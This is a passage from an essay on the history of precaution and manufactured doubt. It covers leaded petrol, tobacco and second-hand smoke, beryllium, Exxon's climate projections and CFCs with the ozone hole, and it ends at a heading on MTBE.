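The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had worked out that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old by measuring lead isotopes in minerals. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere. He later tested deep-sea tuna, ancient mummies and dated layers of Greenland ice.

In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would naturally. Later accounts, including the Oxford Lead Symposium's, put the figure at 600 times the pre-industrial level. Patterson also calculated that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration of lead. These results removed the basis for Kehoe's claim of safety, since his Mexican farmers were contaminated as well, but they did not show that anyone was ill. Kehoe reviewed the paper for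 the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Evidence of harm at ordinary levels came from Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the *Late Lessons* chapter. Blood mostly shows recent exposure, so his team collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 children. In 1979 they reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower. The industry called the difference small, but a fall in average IQ from 100 to 95 roughly doubles the share of children below 70, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and cuts the share above 130 by more than half. Opponents made unfounded accusations of dishonesty against Needleman. Other groups have since confirmed the effect. A pooled analysis of seven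 studies in 2005 found a loss of six IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl), a level that American authorities in the 1960s would have considered far too low to matter.

The phase-out began before Needleman's result, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its interest in Ethyl, announced that it would fit converters to its cars to meet new pollution limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a rule to protect health in 1973, and the industry fought it in court until 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half and average blood lead fell by 37%. The average child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 µg/dl in 1976 to 2.0 µg/dl in 2000. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, wrote that removing lead from petrol took 60 years, compared with two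 years to introduce it.

Britain moved more slowly. Its Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, under Richard Southwood, who later led the first BSE committee, recommended unleaded petrol for all new cars in 1983. The government agreed within half an hour, after a large public campaign and shortly before an election. Most of western Europe had stopped using leaded petrol by 2000. Sales continued in poorer countries. In 2010, two former executives of Octel, a British manufacturer of the lead additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme.

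McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined blood surveys with records of petrol consumption and estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 per person. The estimate includes lead from other sources such as paint, so petrol caused much, but not all, of the loss.

### Four levels of proof

The European Environment Agency set out a scale of levels of proof, with examples from law and policy:

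| Level of proof | Example |
|---|---|
| Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions; evidence of safety that Sweden's 1973 chemicals law required from manufacturers |
| Balance of evidence | The UN climate panel's conclusions of 1995 and 2001 |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | The European Commission's 2000 statement on the precautionary principle |
| Scientific suspicion of risk | Evidence that Swedish regulators needed under the 1973 law to restrict a substance |

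The Swedish law appears twice in the table because it set a different standard of proof for each side. A regulator needed only to suspect harm, while a manufacturer had to dispel nearly all doubt about safety. Kehoe's rule nearly reversed these standards.

Officials can set the standard of proof by how they word a question. In the 1980s the British government asked a Medical Research Council panel, in effect, whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. In 1988 the panel accepted that low exposure had a small negative effect on children's test performance, but it would not say that urban lead levels at the time were definitely harmful. It still thought it prudent to keep reducing exposure. If the government had asked for the lowest dose at which researchers could detect damage, the same studies would have given a more worrying answer. Much of the current argument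 over AI regulation is also about which standard of proof to require.

The scientific convention of allowing false positives only one time in 20 is also a level of proof. The limit for false negatives is usually 20%, according to the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, so researchers accept four times as great a chance of missing a real effect of the size they are looking for. The imbalance makes sense within science because a false finding can spread as others build on it. Someone else can still discover a missed effect, but people keep breathing the fumes in the meantime.

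Many studies do worse than 20%. Researchers who reviewed whale monitoring found that it would miss 72% to 90% of precipitous declines, depending on the species. For polar bears the figure was 55%. Imprecise exposure measurements and contaminated comparison groups also usually hide effects. When a study finds no effect, the most useful figure is the upper end of its confidence interval, which gives the largest effect the data allow. If an effect that large would be serious, the study cannot count as evidence of safety, and a larger one is warranted.

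### When to act

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defines the precautionary principle so that the strength of evidence required depends on the case, including the pros and cons of acting. A simple rule puts this into numbers. Suppose that action costs *C* and would prevent harm *H*, which is real with probability *p*. Acting costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or

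*p* > *C*/*H*.

If action costs 1 billion and the harm would be 20 billion, a regulator should act when the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%, even if the hazard is probably not real. Requiring the balance of evidence, a probability above 50%, would be right only if the harm were about twice the cost of preventing it.

The rule assumes that someone can express *C* and *H* in the same units and estimate both. It also assumes that the action prevents all of the harm; if it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%. The action must have no harmful side effects beyond those counted in *C*, and the authority must decide now and be unable to revise the decision later. The rule does not account for who bears *C* and who suffers *H*.

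Anyone who wants to prevent action has an obvious reason to inflate the estimate of *C*. In 1973 the EPA calculated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. An industry advertisement in *The New York Times* put the figure at a million, about 33 times as much. If a regulator in the example accepted a cost inflated by that factor, *C* would be 33 billion and the threshold would exceed 100%, so even certainty that the hazard was real would not justify acting.

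The option of waiting for research can raise the threshold for acting immediately. Suppose that the 20 billion of harm would build up evenly over 20 years, and that free research would show in five years whether the hazard is real. If it is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, waiting costs 5 billion in harm plus the 1 billion for acting afterwards, so the expected cost of waiting is 6*p* billion. Acting now still costs 1 billion, so the threshold rises from 5% to 1/6, or about 17%. At a probability of 10%, acting now costs 1 billion, waiting costs 0.6 billion on average, and never acting costs 2 billion on average.

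That result holds only if the 1 billion is spent all at once and cannot be recovered. If the action costs 50 million a year and the authority can cancel it, acting during the five years of research costs 250 million and may prevent 5 billion of harm, so the threshold is again 5%. It is also 5% if nobody does the research, because waiting is then the same as doing nothing. The 1926 committee asked for more research, and for decades the only people doing it worked for the industry or took money from it.

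### Benzene, REACH and the Swann Committee

Courts and legislatures have assigned the burden of proof very differently. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol, holding that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law under which regulators should act before harm occurred. The court also allowed them to count lead from petrol together with the lead people absorbed from other sources.

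Four years later the US Supreme Court required more proof from a regulator under a different law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. The agency reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as feasible. The court struck down the new limit. In the leading opinion, four justices held that the agency must first show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. It took the agency until 1987 to reinstate the limit.

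The European Environment Agency called this decision a "straightjacket" that demanded layer upon layer of information. That is somewhat unfair, because the opinion did not require scientific certainty and allowed the regulator to use cautious assumptions. It suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well count as significant. But it left the burden of proof with the regulator, and workers kept breathing benzene at the old limit while the regulator collected evidence.

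The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, which came into force in 2007, puts more of the burden on producers. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year may not sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. Under such a rule Midgley could not have answered Cumming without an experiment. REACH does not go as far as Touart wanted, because authorities who want to restrict a substance generally still have to show that the risk is unacceptable. In 2011 the European Chemicals Agency was still complaining of gaps in the data producers supplied.

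In 1969 the Swann Committee judged that there was enough proof to act on farm antibiotics without waiting for gaps in knowledge to be filled. Bacterial resistance is slow to reverse, so further study could not have undone any harm done in the meantime. Later authorities nevertheless weakened the committee's conclusions by considering only what was precisely known.

### The case against low thresholds

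Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that critics of the principle often predict it would lead to many false alarms. The 5% rule certainly would. If an authority acted on 100 separate hazards, each with a 5% probability, about 95 would turn out to be harmless. It would spend 100 billion and prevent about 100 billion of harm, just breaking even. Few experts can reliably tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk, and if the true probabilities were closer to 1%, the authority would waste most of the money.

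The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that there are risks on all sides, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but also keeps useful ones from the sick. People think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. In the 1920s, for example, a ban on lead in petrol might have exposed more people to benzene, a carcinogen that was one of the alternatives. London's bus company had tested it in a blend with alcohol in 1919.

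Sunstein's argument works well against a rule based only on the hazard being regulated, but less well against *C*/*H*, because the risks of the substitute belong in *C*. An official applying it in 1925 would have had to compare lead with benzene and alcohol, a comparison the conference did not discuss. Sunstein himself supported precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Persson (2016) likewise limited extra precaution to certain conditions, such as when the effects are severe and irreversible, or when missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false alarm.

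A very large *H* causes a different problem. If someone imagines a harm of 20 trillion, the threshold for spending 1 billion falls to 0.005%, and almost any speculation will pass. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) quotes the European Commission's statement of 2000, which guards against this by requiring authorities to identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it scientifically before they invoke the precautionary principle. Lead would have passed that test in 1925, since it was a known poison that had just killed at least eleven workers.

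Regulators can also limit the harm from a false alarm by starting with a modest measure. Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, before Needleman published his study of children's teeth. The industry had warned of substantial costs, but later research found that the economic effect was insignificant. In a model of German blood lead without the limits, average levels rise well above what health officials considered potentially harmful to small children.

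## Tobacco: how an industry manufactured doubt

For decades the makers of leaded petrol funded almost all the research on it, and under the Kehoe rule their critics had to prove harm. The cigarette companies were in a weaker position because outside scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer by the end of 1953. The companies had to rely on *manufactured doubt*, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is.

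Tobacco is the best-documented example of manufactured doubt because the companies' internal files became public. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used industry documents from an anonymous source, from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco. A 1998 settlement with 46 American states made millions more public. Few other industries have had to open their records, so nobody can say how common the practice is.

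### From the Plaza Hotel to the 1969 memo

In mid-December 1953 the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett stayed away, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. They brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In a memo of 24 December, reproduced in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm called the link between smoking and cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could stop people from being interested in their health.

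*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. In it they stated that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious, and that they would pay for objective research. A federal court later found that the companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. According to the court's findings, which the Department of Justice summarises in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, they also privately agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, so smokers could not learn about the danger from competing advertisements.

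The promised research went through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It hired as its associate scientific director Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of a similar foundation that the sugar industry had set up 11 years earlier, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The council's advisory board of respected scientists did not review everything, and from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter in the 2013 *Late Lessons* volume, puts the council's spending on "special projects" between 1972 and 1991 at $14.6 million or more. Lawyers chose these projects and helped to design them and disseminate the results.

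Law firms also paid for research directly, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Such studies could be sound, since lung disease does have other causes. But a company that pays for many papers on other causes and few on smoking can make the role of smoking look uncertain without publishing anything false. Using lawyers also helped the companies keep unwelcome results out of court. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, told its chairman that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that its special projects had since served to find scientists who might testify for the industry.

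The best-known document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product", it says, because doubt is the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The line is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks, although people usually quote it as a confession. The longer passage in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* expresses the hope that a controversy would give the industry a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health", which the writer may have believed favoured the companies.

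Other papers are harder to excuse. In a 1963 memo that PBS also published, Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, privately accepted that nicotine was addictive. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, publicly denied it. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the institute, wrote to its president that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly 20 years. In a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, he wrote that the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

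### Second-hand smoke

In the 1970s the companies began to use the same methods on evidence about passive smoking. A polling firm advised the Tobacco Institute in 1978 to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that it was harmless. Ten years later, at a meeting in London, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive".

The evidence on secondhand smoke was easier to attack. Active smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, while a large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk by 16%. Fairly modest errors in a study can create or hide an effect of that size.

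The most influential early study came from Takeshi Hirayama, who reported in 1981 that second-hand smoke was associated with lung cancer among Japanese wives who said they had never smoked. The industry reasonably objected that some of these women had smoked and that, since smokers tend to marry smokers, their own smoking might explain their cancers. Tobacco companies paid for a study in Japan to test this objection. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. The resulting 1995 paper acknowledged money from tobacco companies but named only one author, an industry consultant called Lee. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had not known that Lee was publishing. He still had the data and reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the industry's objection; including them changed the paper's conclusion.

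Bero also described how Philip Morris selectively published results from a laboratory it bought in Germany in 1970. A coordinator sent findings to executives in the United States, who decided whether to release them. They did not publish evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the laboratory did publish a study suggesting an association between lung cancer and green tea.

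In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its scientific advisers reviewed some of its projects, 70% of which were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Its board of tobacco executives approved other projects separately. Almost two-thirds of those were about second-hand smoke, though most measured exposure rather than illness. Witnesses before several government agencies cited one of the centre's studies as evidence that good ventilation made smoking restrictions unnecessary. A congressional subcommittee found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

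Philip Morris also tried to raise the standard of proof. In the 1990s it lobbied for rules of "good epidemiological practice" under which European officials would disregard any relative risk below 2.0. The relative risk is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so a 16% increase is a relative risk of 1.16. Epidemiologists have good reason to distrust a small relative risk from a single study, but a fixed cut-off would have excluded the evidence on second-hand smoke and lung cancer no matter how many studies agreed or how many people were exposed. The European Union did not adopt the rule.

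### What Barnes and Bero measured

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, tested whether the industry's money was associated with particular conclusions. They collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of the articles without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles. Barnes and Bero then classified each author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

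| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Not affiliated | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for reviews by affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the ratio was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews concluded anything other than "not harmful", but even its lower end indicates a strong association. In a later chapter, Bero misread the odds ratio as "about 90 times more likely". Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as the others to find no harm (94% against 13%).

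None of the other factors predicted the conclusion. Readers therefore could not have avoided the industry's reviews by choosing well-made or peer-reviewed ones. They would have had to know who was paying, which authors often did not disclose. Bero and colleagues had earlier found that 22% of articles from symposia on passive smoking named their source of funding, compared with 60% of journal articles.

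The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it. Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), a memoir by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat, suggests how that could happen. In an early study, Kabat asked detailed questions about exposure, including whether a spouse smoked in the bedroom, and saw no clear link with lung cancer. He drew no conclusion, since he had few cases and expected any effect to be small. The industry later helped pay for another study he co-wrote. Either way, sponsorship gives doubters more time, publications and invitations than they would otherwise have had, so the result is much the same for readers of the literature.

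Barnes and Bero also took a side in the dispute, and Bero had funding from the American Cancer Society. Their count is still striking. Of the 106 reviews, 39 found no harm, and industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of those 39. Without the affiliated authors' reviews, the share finding no harm would have fallen from 37% to 13%.

### Beryllium and Exxon

Beryllium is a light metal used in nuclear weapons. Its dust can cause chronic beryllium disease, an irreversible inflammation of the lungs. *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, by Michaels and Monforton, describes several decades of accumulating evidence that workers were falling ill at exposures below the legal limit. The industry hired public relations and "product defence" consultants to argue that the limit was adequate. When it could no longer credibly deny the illnesses, it gave a new reason for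 delaying a stricter limit.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them, depending on the method of comparison, were consistent with the warming that followed. On average they projected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38% to 66%.

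Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, maintained that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Exxon's own staff had been making such predictions for two decades, and their projections agreed with those of independent scientists at the time. That agreement is more telling than the projections' accuracy, which does not by itself prove that Raymond was insincere, because nobody could check the projections against later temperatures when they were new.

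### Telling manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

Companies are allowed to disagree with their critics, and some of their criticisms are right. The EPA revised its assessment of second-hand smoke in response to valid points from the tobacco industry. When an appeals court upheld the fraud ruling against the cigarette companies in 2009, it distinguished their statements from "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". Three questions help to draw that line, including for the AI companies that critics now compare with tobacco firms:

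- Did the company's private knowledge differ from its public statements?
- Who chose the research questions, scientists or the people defending the product?
- Did the company publish results that went against its interests?

The first question matters most, because only a gap between what a company knew and what it said shows an intention to mislead. It is also the hardest to answer without internal documents. The cigarette companies do badly on all three questions, and on appeal they did not contest the trial court's findings of fact. Exxon does badly on the first but much better on the third, because its scientists published climate research in peer-reviewed journals.

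Brush Wellman, the main American beryllium producer, is a contested case. The Toledo Blade's *Brush devised strategy to shape knowledge* (1999) uses company records to describe a two-day meeting of senior officials at a hotel near Cleveland in 1986. The officials wanted a strategy to protect the company from "adverse medical, legal, public relations or legislative consequences". By 1999, 127 of its workers had developed beryllium disease. Martin Powers, a former executive who had helped devise the strategy, denied any intention to deceive and said the company had always tried to find out what was going on and to tell people what it knew.

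The records are suggestive but not conclusive about what the officials privately knew. In 1986 they knew that disease was increasing and damaging studies were appearing. They could still have believed that the sick workers had breathed more dust than the limit allowed, in which case defending the limit would have been honest. That belief became harder to hold as more cases appeared.

Brush's choice of research questions counts against it. The company based its strategy on the consequences it wanted to avoid, and the industry later changed its argument but still opposed a stricter limit, whereas people trying to find something out usually let their conclusion change with their reasons. The evidence on publication is more favorable to Brush than to the cigarette makers, because the damaging studies did reach the scientific literature and no equivalent of the German laboratory is known.

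Brush therefore ran a campaign to influence the science, but the case that it set out to deceive is much weaker than the case against the tobacco industry. Its chief accuser, David Michaels, also had a stake in the matter. As he explained in The Pump Handle (2008), he had helped the Department of Energy, where he was an official, write a limit for nuclear weapons workers ten times stricter than the general one. He later headed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets the limit for most other American workers.

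### Why companies set warnings aside

A company can ignore a warning without planning to deceive anyone. Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* reviewed the cases in both *Late Lessons* volumes and found that economic motives often explained why companies ignored warnings. In nearly every case, companies thought that carrying on would be profitable. Le Menestrel and Rode added that managers find it psychologically hard to admit that their business conflicts with their values, and that regulatory systems give companies openings to dispute or suppress evidence. They thought that blaming business in hindsight was not always constructive. They suggested that public bodies openly describe the temptations each industry faces and, like Cranor, suggested that companies post bonds.

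Liability is supposed to make companies careful, but the tobacco papers suggest it can also make them afraid of knowing too much. Yeaman worried that a jury would blame a seller who had known of a danger and had the means to make the product safe. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that British American Tobacco should stop producing information abroad that might help people suing the company. A firm with such fears has a reason to avoid research or hand it to lawyers. A duty to supply safety data, such as the one REACH places on chemical producers, removes some of the advantage of not knowing.

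Competition might have broken the industry's silence, since a company with a safer cigarette would have wanted to advertise it. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee warned members that acting out of self-interest, particularly in advertising, would leave the industry vulnerable. Companies also benefited from voluntary agreements with governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, as evidence that companies knew such agreements did not work and promoted them to prevent binding rules.

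### How much delay the campaigns caused

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* attributes significant delays to the industry's disinformation but gives no figure. Estimating one would require knowing how fast governments would have acted without the disinformation, and they are often slow anyway. They were slow to act on Lucy Deane's 1898 reports on asbestos, though nobody campaigned against them. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water suppliers in New England used more than 700 miles of pipe with a lining that contained the solvent PCE, which leached into the drinking water, even though a good deal was already known about its hazards. The European Environment Agency concluded that the science had not been hidden but had failed to prompt action.

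The delay is easiest to trace for particular decisions. In a 1992 report, the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. Bero thought the volume of industry comments had probably delayed the report. The industry then challenged it in court on procedural grounds, won in 1998, and kept its validity in doubt until 2002, ten years after it appeared. But California published a broader assessment in 1997 that answered the industry's criticisms, so officials who wanted to act had a solid basis five years after the EPA's report.

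Beryllium offers a rough comparison. Working from much the same evidence, the US Department of Energy adopted a stricter standard for weapons workers in 1999, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) followed in 2017. The industry's campaign cannot account for all of the 17-year gap, because OSHA also had to meet the demanding standard of proof that the Supreme Court had set in the benzene case. Still, doubt is most useful to an industry seeking delay where the law already requires a lot of evidence from regulators.

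Tobacco companies spent decades calling the dangers of smoking itself an open question, then told courts that everyone had always known cigarettes were bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The historian Robert Proctor, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), called this rewriting history. The companies' defense implies that their campaign had little effect on smokers, but they evidently expected it to have one at the time, because they put more than $600 million into the Tobacco Institute, and a senior Philip Morris executive explained that the aim was to give smokers a "psychological crutch" for continuing.

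The campaigns probably added years to delays that would have been long anyway, and some of the later delay came from litigation alone. In 2006 the trial court ordered the companies to publish corrections. Signs carrying the corrections went up in nearly 200,000 American shops only in October 2023, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

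## CFCs and MTBE: hazards outside the reviewers' disciplines

For the first four decades of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nobody suspected them of causing harm, so their manufacturers had no need for a campaign of doubt. Early refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks killed people. In 1928 General Motors, the parent company of the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, gave the problem to a team under Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had put lead in petrol. According to Designing Buildings' *Chlorofluorocarbons CFCs*, the team adapted a compound that another chemist had discovered, and in 1930 the company set up a division to make it.

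CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous at ordinary exposures and react with almost nothing. It was sensible to check these properties in a gas that might leak into a kitchen, and the results were correct. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, which release the gas deliberately. Nobody had examined what happens to a gas that nothing near the ground destroys. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any source, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

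### The 1974 warning

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out where the gases went and published the answer in *Nature* in 1974. The mechanism has four steps:

1. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain. They last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs harmful ultraviolet light.
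2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and loses its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The fourth step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

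Before 1974, society as a whole did not know that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. After that, governments had a credible warning, though it was based on laboratory chemistry and calculation because nobody had measured any ozone loss. The European Environment Agency described what followed as regulatory neglect that lasted until there was firm evidence of damage. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) called it an immediate global response, citing consumer boycotts and the phase-out of CFC sprays in Canada, the United States and some Nordic countries. Both descriptions are partly right. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, which was quick compared with the response to asbestos or lead, but CFCs continued to be used in refrigerators and other products.

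### The hole over Antarctica

Scientists expected CFCs to damage the ozone layer slowly. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recalled in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that models predicted total ozone would fall by about 1% per decade worldwide, with the loss appearing first at an altitude of around 40 kilometres. Natural variation would have hidden such a change for a decade or longer.

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley station since the 1950s. Jonathan Shanklin, who was working through a backlog of the data, told Euronews (2021) that he had wanted to show visitors at an open day that ozone had not changed and they needn't worry about spray cans. But the recent figures were lower. In May 1985 Shanklin, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner reported that early spring ozone over Halley had fallen by almost half in ten years. EBSCO's *Researchers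 Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* credits this result with starting a massive research effort.

They blamed chlorine, but other scientists proposed that rising air had diluted the ozone or that the solar cycle was responsible. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested that clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere provide surfaces on which chlorine changes into forms that attack ozone. Aircraft measurements in 1987 supported this explanation. Molina and Rowland had foreseen the hazard 11 years before the Halley paper, but no one had foreseen how large the ozone loss would be or where it would appear.

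### Did NASA throw the data away?

According to a well-known story, NASA's satellite detected the ozone hole first, but the agency's computers discarded the readings. In the version the European Environment Agency repeated in 2001, scientists considered the satellite results suspect and set them aside. Teaching material such as the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* goes further, saying that researchers instructed the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range.

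Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, gave a different account in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (The IMS Bulletin, 1990). The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year. The software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units as a possible error but did not delete it. No reliable measurement that low existed before 1983. (One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.)

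Processing ran months behind, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until the middle of 1984. It noticed a sudden jump in flagged readings and compared them with its only Antarctic ground data, from the South Pole station, which showed a normal 300 units. The South Pole readings were wrong because the instrument there had been set to the wrong wavelengths, but NASA did not know that and doubted its satellite. The next season's South Pole data agreed with the satellite. In December 1984, five months before the British paper came out, the team submitted a summary to a conference. McPeters traced the legend to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data and had answered a television interviewer's question incorrectly.

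McPeters had a reputation to defend, but documents support the main points of his account. The conference summary exists, and the South Pole group withdrew its 1983 figures in 1986. Farman's memories, quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), were less flattering. He recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody was looking at the data. The December 1984 summary shows that someone was examining the data at least by then.

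An earlier episode is harder to judge. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalled plotting rejected satellite readings from 1970–71 for the NASA team in 1978 and finding that most lay over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Those readings may have been errors, since ozone at Halley did not fall below 200 units until 1983.

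The evidence shows that NASA kept the data and was investigating before the British published. The team did doubt the readings for several months, but with good reason.

The better-documented failure was in communication. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while the satellite team was at the Goddard centre in Maryland, and there is no record that anyone passed the letter on. Goddard had not yet processed its own data, so it could not have answered at once. But the letter would have given the team a second ground station to compare with in mid-1984, when the South Pole figures misled it. Halley's data were also missing from the shared international archive, and a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, drew little notice when he presented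 low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984. This institutional ignorance was brief and probably caused a delay of less than a year.

### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

In September 1987, while the aircraft campaign was still under way, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required CFC production to fall by half by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments ended almost all of it. Bhartia and McPeters thought the ozone hole had arguably not influenced the signing directly, because a phase-out was already being planned, but had done much to win public acceptance.

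Industry had less to lose over CFCs than over lead, where the Ethyl Corporation had been founded to make a single additive. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, first resisted controls and then supported them. One reason, according to earth.fm, was that the 1978 American spray ban had spurred the development of alternatives that DuPont could sell abroad. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* likewise argues that progress on substitutes began long before the treaty and made agreement easier. It also helped that people could easily give up CFC spray cans, and that a thinner ozone layer threatened rich countries as well as poor ones.

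The ozone layer is recovering, though weather makes any single year a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at its peak. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributed its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept the air over Antarctica cold. Ozone concentrations inside it were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

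The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, as Wang (2026) noted in a report for the news agency Xinhua. A 2016 amendment requires countries to cut back on hydrofluorocarbons.

### MTBE: the knowledge was in another department

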